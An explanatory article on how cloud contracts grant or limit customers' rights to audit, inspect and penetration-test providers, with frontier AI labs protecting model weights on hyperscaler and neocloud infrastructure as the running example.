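# Audit, inspection and penetration-testing rights in cloud contracts

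## What a cloud customer can and cannot check for itself

A cloud customer rents a provider's computers over a network to run its software and store its data. The computers are in buildings that the customer's staff usually may not enter. The provider promises to keep all of this secure, but the customer has few ways to find out whether it does. Some contracts therefore include a right to audit, which lets the customer, or someone it appoints, check whether the provider keeps this promise. Inspection is the part of an audit that takes place on the provider's premises or directly on its systems and records. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

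European financial law requires banks to get such terms from their technology suppliers. Most other customers get what they can negotiate, including frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train the most capable AI models. Labs rent computing power from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They also rent it from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips.

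### The layers of a hosted AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of servers wired together to work on one job. Each server holds several accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Several layers separate the street outside from the customer's software, and different people may control each layer.

The lowest is the site: the fence, the guards, the cameras, and the badge system that controls entry to the machine halls. According to NPSA, the UK government's authority on physical and personnel security, data center operators often have fairly few of their own staff on site, and people from other organisations work alongside them.

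A data center's power and cooling systems have their own industrial control computers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists attacks on these controls as one way to put a data center out of service.

Above them are several networks. One carries traffic between accelerators at very high speed, and another connects the servers to the outside world. A third, the management network, lets administrators reach the servers even when their operating systems are down.

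That third network connects to the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard that most customers never see. An administrator can use it to restart the machine remotely, change how it boots, or install new firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because firmware runs with high privileges and survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Some network cards pose the same problem because they contain a small computer with its own operating system.

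The next layer is virtualisation, in which a program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines so that customers can share it. Infrastructure is called multi-tenant when it serves several customers at once and keeps them apart mainly by software. A provider can also omit this layer and rent out whole physical servers, which is called bare metal. The customer's own software sits on top of all the other layers.

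Whoever controls a lower layer can often read or alter what runs above it, while software at the top can detect little about the layers below. A customer logged in to its own virtual machine can list its programs and check whether they are up to date, but it cannot see who has a login to the management controller or who has been near the rack.

### Who controls each layer

How much of this stack the customer controls depends on how it rents, and it controls the least in a shared hyperscaler region. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon is responsible for everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the building's physical security. The customer looks after the operating system inside its virtual machine and whatever it installs there.

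A dedicated cluster is a group of machines that the provider owns and runs but reserves for one customer. This keeps other customers off those machines, where one who breaks out of a virtual machine may reach another's data. It does not by itself change the boundary between customer and provider. In an example from outside the hyperscalers, *Anthropic Secures 300-Megawatt Compute Deal with SpaceX for Data Center* (Joshi, 2026) reported that Anthropic took all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, in May 2026.

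With neocloud bare metal, the customer also takes over the server's main operating system. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, write that frontier labs choose bare metal for security reasons and generally limit the operator to read-only access. This keeps the operator out of much of the software, but its technicians still open the cases and replace parts, and its administrators normally still run the management network. A neocloud may also rent its space, in which case another company guards the building.

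In the last arrangement, the customer leases all or part of a building and fills it with servers it controls. *The data hall*, guidance from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, says that customers renting entire halls are usually responsible for their own security there, which creates a second perimeter inside the landlord's. It suggests that these customers consider an access-control system independent of the landlord's.

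| Layer | Shared hyperscaler region | Dedicated hyperscaler cluster | Neocloud bare metal | Leased building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and guards | Provider | Provider | Provider or its landlord | Landlord outside, customer in its own halls |
| Power and cooling controls | Provider | Provider | Provider or its landlord | Usually landlord |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer, inside its halls |
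| Firmware and management controllers | Provider | Provider | Usually provider | Customer |
| Virtualisation | Provider | Usually provider | None, unless the customer adds it | Customer |
| Customer software | Customer | Customer | Customer, including the main operating system | Customer |

These positions are typical, but a contract can change any of them. A large lab will also fall into several columns. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists, besides the SpaceX agreement, a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion and a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky. In June 2026, The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* relayed a report that the company planned to lease and manage its own data centers and had preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt. Even in a data center that a lab leases, another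 company's employees may run the plant. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, would "develop, operate and lease" data centers to Anthropic.

### The division of security duties

Cloud providers publish a "shared responsibility model" that divides security duties between them and their customers. In AWS's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" it. Both have some of the same duties. For example, Amazon patches its infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating systems. The customer "fully inherits" physical and environmental controls, meaning it relies on Amazon's and adds none of its own. AWS points customers to its control and compliance documentation for verification.

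Neoclouds divide responsibility in a similar way, though the exact division depends on the product. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* assigns the company duties starting at the physical level and leaves the client responsible for its applications and data. For its managed Kubernetes service (Kubernetes is software that schedules programs across many servers), CoreWeave also supplies the operating system image and the drivers, so the customer controls less than it would on pure bare metal. CoreWeave finds faulty hardware, takes the server out of use and replaces the part without the customer having to ask, so people unknown to the customer routinely handle machines that have just been running its work. CoreWeave says it accesses customer data only as needed for critical operations.

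A customer can learn from a table of duties who is responsible for disabling a badge or updating a controller, but not whether anyone has done it.

### Why a frontier lab cares

Most customers need to protect their data. A frontier lab also needs to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, said that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

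Model weights are hard to hide from the machine's host. A lab can encrypt them in storage and in transit, but the accelerators have to compute with them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the exposure grows after deployment. During training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a deployed model's weights sit unchanged in accelerator memory for long periods, in many copies, on hardware whose operators the lab "cannot audit or control".

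Confidential computing is the main technical way for a customer to check what is running on a provider's machines. The processor sets up a protected area that even the hypervisor cannot read, and it can prove to the customer which software is running there. The customer then no longer has to trust much of the provider's software, but still has to trust the people who can touch the machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud clusters, has to assume that whoever racks and cables the servers will not physically attack the chips, and notes that in a cloud this is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, likewise points out that the threat models behind commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. Jain and colleagues add that most models in service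 run without confidential computing, partly because it slows them down.

Anyone with enough access to the host's machines could copy the weights, including the host's own staff. In tests of 25 neoclouds, Nanos and colleagues found an example. One provider confirmed that its infrastructure key gave full administrator rights on every server in the cluster. An employee with such a key could copy the weights without a sophisticated attack. The cluster was a test system still being commissioned, and nobody suggested that anyone had misused the key.

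The likelihood of such a theft is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The absence of known cases offers little reassurance to a lab that would depend on its host to notice a theft.

### Four ways of checking

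Suppose a technician who serviced a lab's servers left the job in March, and the lab wants to know whether someone disabled the technician's badge. The lab has four ways to find out, and they give different kinds of answer.

**Reading an assurance report.** An assurance report is a report or certificate that a provider commissions from an auditor and shares with many customers. The common ones are SOC 2, an accountant's report on security controls, and ISO/IEC 27001, a certificate for how an organisation manages information security. According to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Report Example*, a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed at one moment, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. A typical report, such as METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), contains the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, a description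 of the system, and the controls, including those on physical access.

For the badge, a Type 2 auditor would probably use the method that the compliance-software vendor Openlane describes for computer accounts, comparing the personnel department's list of leavers with the list of people who still have access. This is a real test because the auditor sees the records, but the customer learns only whether the auditor found exceptions. It does not learn about this technician, whom the auditor may never have sampled.

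A Type 2 report's conclusions apply only to the period it covers, as Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026) states. The report for Discourse (2026), a forum-software company, runs from June 2025 to the end of May 2026, so a customer who opens it in December learns nothing about the six months since. A report is also limited by the standard behind it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data center standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the stray signals through which equipment can leak information, except in classified settings.

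**Sending questions.** A customer can ask questions as specific as it likes. If it asks "On what date did you disable this person's badge?", the provider may reply with a date, and perhaps an extract from the log. CPNI suggests that customers also ask whether the data center keeps fault and maintenance records, and whether these will be detailed enough to show suspicious patterns. Questions can reveal things that no customer could see from its own servers, which is why Nanos and colleagues interviewed providers about their firmware management and network design. However, the customer has only the provider's word for the answers. It must also know what to ask, and most customers would never have heard of the technician.

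**Inspecting.** An inspector goes to the badge system, pulls the list of active badges and compares it with the list of leavers. If the technician worked for a maintenance contractor, the name will not be on the provider's own list of leavers, so a check against that list alone will miss the badge. An inspector on site can notice this and ask for the contractor's list as well. The same visit can also find a broken tamper seal or a propped-open door. However, it covers only one site on one day, and looking at a server does not reveal altered firmware inside it.

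**Authorized penetration testing.** A tester can try the old badge at the door. If the door opens, the badge still works, whatever the paperwork shows. If it stays shut, the tester still doesn't know whether the technician's remote login works or whether anyone used the badge in April. Tests run from inside a customer's own rented servers can't reach the badge system, but they can find other serious faults. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues could see 532 names of machines and endpoints, including other customers'. Providers also commission their own penetration tests, and CoreWeave's *The bar CISOs should set for AI infrastructure* says CoreWeave does so, but these give the customer another report to read rather than a way to check for itself.

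A customer can review documents and ask questions with little more than the provider's willingness to respond. Inspecting a site requires the owner's permission, and penetration testing someone else's computers without permission is a crime in most countries. A customer that wants to do either has to get permission in the contract beforehand.

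## The parts of an audit clause

An audit clause gives permission for an audit, often in a page or less, and sets the conditions: who may come, what they may look at, how soon, who pays, and what happens if they find something wrong. Even when a contract opens with a broad right to audit, these conditions can remove most of it.

### The European baseline

Many cloud audit clauses start from Article 28 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is one that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud customer is usually the controller and its provider the processor. Under Article 28(3)(h), their contract must oblige the processor to give the controller all the information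 needed to show compliance with the article, and to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections", by the controller or an auditor it appoints.

The article sets no rules on notice, frequency or cost. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, fills some of these gaps in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Under the guidelines, the provider may propose an auditor, but the customer makes the final choice. The customer also decides whether the audit happens remotely or on site, taking security concerns into account, and can dispute its scope, method and results. The two sides may divide the costs as they like, but the EDPB warns against fees so high that the right to audit becomes "purely theoretical".

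The GDPR protects only personal data. A frontier lab's user chats contain a lot of it, but its model weights may contain little or none. A lab that copies standard privacy wording into its contract may therefore get a right to audit how the provider protects the chats, but no clear right to audit how it protects the weights. A site visit would help the lab check both, but the provider could refuse to show anything that matters only to the weights.

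### How the hyperscalers meet the duty

The standard terms of AWS, Google and Microsoft all provide for customer audits, and the three companies expect assurance reports to satisfy most customers.

Under AWS's terms for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud within the EU, customers exercise their audit right by instructing AWS to carry out the yearly audit it already commissions (AWS, 2025). AWS chooses and pays the auditor, and the customer can read the report under a confidentiality agreement. A customer can request a different audit in writing and may end the contract if AWS declines. These terms are hard to reconcile with the EDPB's view that the customer has the final choice, although AWS could reply that the customer made its choice when it signed.

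Under its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google lets the customer or an independent auditor carry out an inspection "if required under Applicable Privacy Law". Google also counts a customer's review of its certificates and SOC reports as an audit. A customer with European personal data can ask for an inspection, but one concerned only about model weights may be limited to reviewing the documents.

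Microsoft (2025) promises the most. Under its April 2025 addendum, if reports cannot reasonably satisfy the customer's audit requirements under data protection law, Microsoft must respond to further audit instructions and open the relevant systems and facilities, including those of its subprocessors, the companies it hires to handle the data. The two sides must first agree on the scope, timing, duration, evidence and fees, but Microsoft may not use this step to delay the audit unreasonably. Microsoft has since issued newer editions, most recently in November 2026.

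### Who may audit, and what they may see

A strong clause gives access to the customer's own staff, any firm the customer chooses, and the customer's regulators. Google's terms come fairly close for customers that qualify for an inspection. Google can reject an appointed auditor that is unqualified, not independent, a competitor or "otherwise manifestly unsuitable", and the customer must then appoint another or do the audit itself. A frontier lab competes with Google, which also makes AI models, but Google can object only to appointed auditors, so the lab could still send its own staff.

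Microsoft's wording is weaker on this point, because only an independent, accredited audit firm may do the work. A lab's own security engineers would have no right to accompany the auditors, even though they probably know best what an attack on the lab's weights would look like.

Microsoft's terms are the stronger ones on what the auditor may see. They cover processing systems, facilities and supporting documentation, but exclude other customers' data and systems not involved in the service. A weak clause covers only the documentation. Even Microsoft's list omits staff interviews, and "supporting documentation" could mean either a log or a policy about logs. A strong clause therefore names the records (badge entries, logins to the management controllers, camera footage and maintenance tickets) and lets the auditor question the people who keep them.

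### When an audit can happen

The strongest trigger for an audit is the customer's own decision to hold one. European banking rules require this discretion for a bank's most important outsourced functions, according to *Audit rights in outsourcing* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Suppliers resist it, and the firm says the two sides have responded by negotiating a list of circumstances in which the customer may carry out its own audit.

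Law Insider's *Additional Business Terms for Reviews and Audits*, a collection of clauses from real contracts, includes one from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. It lets customers audit if there has been a data incident in the past six months, if there is reasonable suspicion of one, or if they pay all of Upwork's reasonable costs. The "reasonable suspicion" condition is valuable because without it, a customer that doesn't pay these costs would have to show that an incident took place before it could look for the evidence.

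The definition of an incident matters for the same reason. AWS defines a security incident as a breach of its security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of customer data, or to unauthorised access to it. AWS has no duty to report unsuccessful attempts, such as port scans and failed logins. If an audit right depended on that definition, an attack that had not yet succeeded would not entitle the customer to an audit.

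A weak clause also limits how often the customer may request an audit. One contract in Law Insider's *Audits and processing* allows one request in any twelve months, so a customer that uses it for a routine audit in January cannot request another after a breach in March. A stronger clause allows a routine audit every year and does not count audits after a suspected incident towards the limit.

An audit clause also covers notice and duration. Microsoft asks for "reasonable advance notice" and limits audits to business hours, and both Microsoft and Google want to agree on the dates and duration beforehand. A duty to agree can be worse for the customer than a long notice period, because the parties may never agree. A strong clause specifies notice in days for routine audits and in hours after a suspected intrusion. It also lets the auditors stay until they have finished, since in one day they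 can walk through a large AI data center but examine no more than a small sample of its servers.

### Costs and findings

Under Microsoft's terms, the customer pays all the costs of an audit, including the time Microsoft's staff spend on it. Google may charge a fee based on its reasonable costs and must explain the fee in advance. A stronger clause makes the provider pay if the audit finds a serious breach. Microsoft's terms for checking that customers have paid for their software similarly make the customer cover the cost of the check if unlicensed use reaches 5% of the total.

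A fee that deters a small company would matter little to a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the lab can concede on cost in exchange for a faster trigger.

AWS and Microsoft treat the reports of their own audits as their confidential information. If a customer's audit finds that Microsoft has materially broken its obligations, the customer must share the report with Microsoft, which is sensible because Microsoft has to fix the problem. A weak clause makes the findings the provider's property and bars the customer from passing them on to anyone else. A lab that found a tampered management controller could not then warn a government agency or another lab with servers in the same building. A strong clause makes the findings the customer's property and lets the customer show them to regulators, insurers and investigators after removing anything about other customers.

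### Repairs and refusals

Microsoft must "promptly cure any material non-compliance" that a customer's audit finds, though this wording leaves room for argument about what counts as prompt or material. Google's audit provisions contain no such duty, so its customer would have to rely on Google's general promise to maintain its security measures. The software licensing terms are much more exact. A customer found with unlicensed software has 30 days to order the missing licences, and if the shortfall reaches 5%, it pays 125% of the normal price. An audit clause could be just as exact, with a deadline for each level of severity, a charge for missing it, and a second visit to check the repair.

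If the provider refuses access, a weak clause, such as the one in AWS's terms, only lets the customer terminate the contract. Termination is a credible threat from a customer that can move its data in a weekend, but a lab in the middle of a training run on tens of thousands of chips has nowhere to move it at short notice. Nothing in the AWS addendum releases a customer from its spending commitments either. A strong clause adds smaller penalties that the lab could use, such as withholding part of the fee until the auditors get access. If the refusal continued, the lab could leave without penalty and recover what it had prepaid.

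Most of the weak terms look reasonable on their own. A provider has good grounds to offer an existing report first, to keep a competitor's staff out of its facilities, and to ask what an audit will cover before fixing a date. Together, however, these terms let a provider avoid an audit without ever refusing one. It can send the report, ask for a more precise scope, object to the auditor and then quote a fee, all without breaking the contract. In practice, the customer can only negotiate for the inspection that the contract entitles it to.

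### Flow-down to landlords and guards

A lab's contract with a neocloud normally binds only the two of them. If the neocloud rents its data halls and the landlord hires a security company, the guards are three contracts away from the lab. A flow-down clause requires the provider to impose the same terms on its subcontractors and landlords.

Under Article 28(4) of the GDPR, a processor that hires another processor must impose the same data protection obligations on it, and remains fully liable to the customer for the second processor's performance. According to the EDPB's guidelines, these obligations include allowing audits. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB added that customers should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available, and that the first processor must hand over its subcontracts on request. The model contract in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915*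 gives customers the same right to a copy, with business secrets blacked out. The EDPB recommends that customers check a sample of subcontracts, and check more closely where the risk is higher, but does not expect them to read every one.

All of this applies only to companies that process personal data for the customer. A landlord that supplies locked floor space and power normally does not, and neither does its guard company. The providers' terms are narrow too. One edition of Google's addendum defines a subprocessor as a company with "logical access" to customer data, meaning access through software, which excludes anyone who has only physical access to the machines. AWS passes on its own obligations to a subprocessor only to the extent that the subprocessor performs the same data processing services. Microsoft states that its audit commitments for a tool that scans data in other companies'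 clouds do not extend to those companies' computers or data centers.

A lab therefore has to write the physical part of the chain itself. If it wants the guard company's list of former employees to compare with the active badges, its contract must oblige the neocloud to get the list, the lease must oblige the landlord to get it, and the guarding contract must oblige the security company to hand it over. If any of the three contracts lacks the term, the lab may never see the list. Similarly, Pinsent Masons say that suppliers that run their services on a large cloud are often willing to grant full audit rights but cannot obtain them from the cloud provider. A neocloud that promised access and can't deliver it has broken its contract, and the lab may be able to claim damages, though it would still not have the list.

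Notice periods cause a similar problem. A right to enter within 48 hours is useless if the lease requires thirty days' notice for visitors.

A weak flow-down term requires the neocloud only to make "reasonable efforts" to pass the audit terms on. AWS makes a firmer promise to impose "appropriate contractual obligations" on its subcontractors, but it does not specify the obligations, and the promise covers only outside companies that perform a material part of the service. A strong term requires the neocloud to produce signed consent from the landlord and the guard company before the lab installs any weights. The best time for the neocloud to get the landlord's consent is before it signs the lease, because afterward the landlord has little reason to reopen the terms.

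The chain can also change after signing. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft had cut its notice of new AI subprocessors from six months to 30 days. AWS also gives 30 days' notice. An AWS customer that objects can end the contract, stop using the affected service or move its data to another EU region. The provider may also know less about its suppliers than the customer assumes. Microsoft has its suppliers attest to their own compliance once a year, and may require independent verification only from those that handle higher-risk data.

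### One suspected intrusion under two clauses

Suppose a lab rents bare-metal servers from a neocloud in a leased building. At 2 a.m. on 1 October, three of them restart and come back with changed boot settings. Nobody at the lab ordered this. The lab's logs show the restarts, but only the neocloud can read the management controllers' logs, which show who logged in. Someone has used the remote login of a technician who left in March.

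Under the weak clause, the neocloud offers reports first, and the lab may audit only after a confirmed incident or at its own expense. The two sides must agree on scope and dates, the neocloud may reject the auditor, and it need only make reasonable efforts to get its landlord's cooperation. Under the strong clause, the lab may audit on reasonable suspicion. The neocloud has approved several audit firms in advance, the landlord and the guard company have accepted the same terms, and every step has a deadline.

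The timing depends on two assumptions. The landlord's cameras keep footage for 30 days, and the neocloud issues its SOC 2 reports on the same schedule as AWS. A report comes out every six months, about six weeks after the end of the twelve-month period it covers. The neocloud's periods end in March and September.

| Day | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The neocloud replies that it has confirmed no incident. It sends its latest SOC 2 report, which covers the year to March. | The neocloud and the landlord must preserve all logs and footage and leave the three servers untouched. |
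| 2 | The lab explains why the report cannot answer its question. | The lab receives the controller logins and door records, and finds the former technician's account among them. |
| 4 | The neocloud agrees to an audit at the lab's expense and asks for a proposed scope. | An approved auditor arrives, copies the servers' firmware and questions the night staff. The footage shows nobody near the racks, so the intruder probably came in over the network. |
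| 7 | The two sides exchange drafts of the scope. | The auditor reports. The neocloud disables the account and replaces its administrator keys. |
| 14 | The neocloud rejects the lab's auditor, which also works for a rival cloud. | The auditor returns and finds two more accounts of former staff. The lab withholds part of the fee until the neocloud closes them. |

Under the weak clause, the cameras overwrite their footage of the intrusion on day 31. A new SOC 2 report arrives on day 42, but it covers the year to 30 September, which ended a few hours before the intrusion. On day 50 a second auditor, acceptable to both sides, gets one day on site and finds the technician's account still active. By then the controllers have overwritten their logs for 1 October, and the landlord, which never agreed to any audit, does not share its door records. The neocloud closes the account and disputes that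 a single forgotten login was a material breach. The lab can accept this or leave. The first SOC 2 report that covers the night of the intrusion appears on about day 224.

Even under the strong clause, the lab may not find out whether the intruder copied the weights, because a login record does not show everything a person did after logging in. But the lab knows on day 2 that a stranger had administrator access, and it can take its weights off those servers. Under the weak clause, it has to decide whether to move them with three unexplained restarts as its only evidence.

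## Why large cloud providers resist customer audits

Few customers could get a hyperscaler to agree to strong audit rights. Providers' reasons deserve consideration because several concern the safety of other customers. U.S. Department of the Treasury officials interviewed cloud companies for *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, published in February 2023. Some of the companies doubted the value of repeated data center audits, arguing that they often added little assurance and were hard to accommodate at scale while keeping a shared environment secure. Most of the providers' objections apply most strongly to multi-tenant services, and some barely apply when one customer fills a whole building.

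### Other customers' secrets

A large cloud provider owes confidentiality to every customer in a data center, including the auditor's competitors. An auditor who walks past closed racks learns little about those customers, but the useful evidence is in the records, and shared systems mix many customers' records together. For example, if someone may have misused an administrator's account on a lab's servers, the auditor needs to see everything that account did that week. The same log may show which other companies use the site and how fast they are adding machines.

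These duties can bind a provider even when everyone involved would prefer otherwise. In 2023, intruders broke into Microsoft's email service and accessed accounts, including the personal ones of some US government employees. Legal restrictions at first prevented Microsoft from giving the employees' names to their agencies, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigates major incidents.

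An independent auditor can solve most of this problem by reading the whole log under a confidentiality agreement and telling the lab only what concerns it. Confidentiality is therefore a fair reason to insist on an outside auditor, as Microsoft's terms do, but a poor reason for the provider to remove entries from the log first, because the auditor could not tell what was missing. A building with a single tenant has no other customers to protect, although the provider's administrator accounts may also have access to other buildings.

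### Visitors and findings as a security risk

Every visitor to a data center could plant a device or learn more about its layout. Written findings may be more dangerous. An audit report can list weaknesses that the provider has not yet fixed, and every customer that receives a copy stores it on its own network, which may be easier to break into than the provider's. Intruders look for this kind of document. In 2021 the group behind a later email intrusion accessed files on Microsoft's corporate network, and Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group seemed to want information on how the company manages its Azure cloud and its login systems.

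Providers can deal with visiting auditors more easily than with the auditors' findings. Repair crews and contractors enter data centers all the time, and a provider can watch two auditors more closely than it can watch people who come every day. To protect the findings, the provider can let the customer read the report on the provider's premises without keeping a copy. It can also disclose the severity and repair date at once and hold back the technical details until the repair is done. Holding back details works for a weakness in the shared service but works badly for one on an AI lab's own servers, because the lab needs the details immediately to decide whether to move its model weights.

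### The number of visits

Whether individual audits are workable depends on how many customers have the right to inspect, how long they stay and how many sites they want to see. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 customers have the right to inspect a provider with 100 sites, and each customer visits two sites a year for two days each. If sites receive visitors on 250 working days a year, each site would host an average of 16 customers per working day, and that number would grow in proportion to the number of customers.

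The customers would need 100,000 × 2 × 2 = 400,000 visit-days a year. The provider has 100 × 250 = 25,000 site-days. Each site would therefore have an average of 16 groups of auditors every working day. If a site could safely take only one group at a time, one year's visits would take 16 years.

Most customers would never use the right. If 1% of them did, they would need only 4,000 visit-days, and each site would have auditors in it on 40 days of the year. A provider could manage that if the visits were spread out, but they would not be. After a well-publicised break-in, those 1,000 customers might all ask to see the same site within a month. At two days each over 20 working days, that site would have to receive 100 groups a day, so the provider could not honour the right when customers most wanted to use it.

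| Illustrative case | Visit-days needed | Sites visited | Groups per site per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 customers visit | 400,000 in a year | 100 | 16 |
| 1% of customers visit | 4,000 in a year | 100 | 0.16 |
| The same 1% all want one site in one month | 2,000 in a month | 1 | 100 |
| One lab fills one building | 20 in a year | 1 | 0.08 |

The last row shows a lab that has a building to itself and inspects it four times a year for five days each, using 20 of the 250 working days. No queue forms after an incident because no other customer has a reason to inspect that building. The provider could agree to the same contract term with 50 such tenants in 50 buildings without making any one building busier, though its central security staff would have more questions to answer. A neocloud with a few dozen large customers would also struggle to argue that it has too many customers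 to allow inspections, even where those customers share a site.

Hyperscalers can reduce the load of customer audits without refusing them, by limiting audit rights to their largest customers or letting groups of customers share a pooled audit.

### One service for everyone

A large cloud provider keeps its prices down by running much the same service for all its customers. If one customer's auditor wants administrator logs kept for ten years and another's wants them deleted after one, the provider can satisfy both only by running, maintaining and securing two versions of the service.

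The 2023 intrusion gives this objection some support. Microsoft was using several code libraries to check login tokens, the digital passes that show a user has signed in. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that this variety made it harder to check tokens correctly everywhere. One of the flaws the intruders exploited also originated in customers' requests for a single place to look up the signing keys for consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that had to tell the two kinds of key apart.

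An audit clause can require the provider to fix breaches of its own security promises but let it choose how, so that customers cannot use audits to redesign the service. Many serious findings would matter to every customer, so on a uniform service one customer's audit could lead to a repair that protects them all. Providers may find this uncomfortable too, because all the other customers could use that customer's written finding as evidence in a claim.

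A lab with a dedicated building is asking for a smaller exception than a customer in a shared one. The provider has already agreed to run that site for one customer, and a stricter badge rule there need not change anything elsewhere. Changing the software that the provider uses to administer all its sites, however, would affect other sites too.

### What customers have managed to negotiate

*Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), by Hon, Millard and Walden of Queen Mary University of London, was the first in-depth study of how customers negotiate these terms. It drew on sources including interviews with providers, customers and others in the market, and concentrated on cases where a customer had asked for changes to the standard terms and how far the provider agreed. The most negotiated terms included the provider's liability and service levels. A customer with limited leverage may have to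 choose between these terms, which determine what it receives if something goes wrong, and an audit right, which helps it find problems beforehand.

Banks that adopted cloud services early told the Treasury that audit rights had been particularly difficult to negotiate. By 2023, financial firms' cloud contracts increasingly allowed audits by the firm, someone it appointed or its regulator, usually for a fee that covered the provider's time and materials. Larger institutions said they sometimes got better audit rights and access to information than smaller ones. Some American institutions believed they had a harder time obtaining audit rights than European ones, whose regulators required such rights.

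Protecting other tenants' confidentiality cannot explain why large banks get better audit terms than small ones, because auditors from both walk through the same shared hall. A limit on the number of visits could explain it, since a provider that can accommodate only a few would offer them to its biggest customers. Bargaining power explains it equally well. Neither explains why European banks would find it easier to get these terms than American banks of the same size, as the American banks claim. If they are right, providers can accommodate more audits than they volunteer.

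The Treasury found that providers have strong incentives not to negotiate with customers individually, because they sell the same services to many customers in many countries. Even the largest financial institutions reported difficulty negotiating, although the three big American providers still compete with one another. One early adopter received a draft contract that let the provider terminate the service without notice, and had to bargain for a notice period.

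Early adopters and institutions with prominent relationships were generally more satisfied with how much providers told them. Other customers wanted the results of security tests, which written documentation did not include. Some learned how many data centers they relied on only when the provider had an incident. The Treasury concluded that the two sides had not yet found the right balance, and warned that one-sided contracts could leave institutions unable to measure their own risks.

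Financial firms and their trade associations responded with a list of demands in SIFMA's *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024). They wanted providers to give every financial customer direct access to all key facilities at least once a year, on site or virtually, and to show evidence for all their security controls. They sent a draft to AWS, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft in March 2024 and met them twice in April. The providers favoured a flexible approach based on risk and the shared responsibility model. They also complained that managing special clauses for each customer with enough leverage to demand them was cumbersome and put providers in an untenable position. The final paper took in some of the providers' comments but still asked for yearly access. It concluded that without such changes, small and medium-sized institutions would continue to suffer from uneven bargaining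 power.

The providers have the better argument about physical visits. Customers have a much stronger case for seeing evidence than for seeing every building. If the imaginary provider with 100 sites had 1,000 financial customers, and each spent one day a year at every site, each building would have an average of four groups of auditors in it every working day. Virtual access would end the visits, but the provider's staff would still have to pull the records and answer the questions.

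### Tours and assurance reports

Hyperscalers are right to call a tour of a data hall weak evidence, because they separate customers mainly through software. A visitor cannot see whether the provider manages its passwords well, and the systems that control logins may be in another building. This is a reason for providers to offer records instead, like those that exposed the former technician's account in the October example. Frontier labs also get more from a tour than most banks would, because someone with physical access to an AI chip may be able to bypass its built-in protections.

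The providers' best argument is that assurance reports already give customers the information they want from an audit. The auditor who writes a Type 2 report has months of evidence and may know the systems from earlier years, while a customer's auditor might have two days. One report can also serve thousands of customers. Such a report is probably enough for a company that stores ordinary business files in the cloud.

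Some financial institutions told the Treasury that SOC 2 reports were helpful but not sufficient for understanding the risks of particular services. SOC 2 does not prescribe specific controls, so two providers can receive clean reports after quite different tests. Two cases at Microsoft show what the paperwork can omit and how much an inspection would have added.

### The signing key from 2016

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016 for signing consumers' login tokens, and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software distinguished between keys meant that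 it also gave access to business and government accounts.

A provider normally replaces such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys infrequently and by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. Microsoft was supposed to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key still worked two years later.

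The Cyber Safety Review Board found that US government security requirements did not consistently demand sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. A provider could therefore meet the requirements while a seven-year-old key remained active, and customers could not have relied on compliance documents to reveal it.

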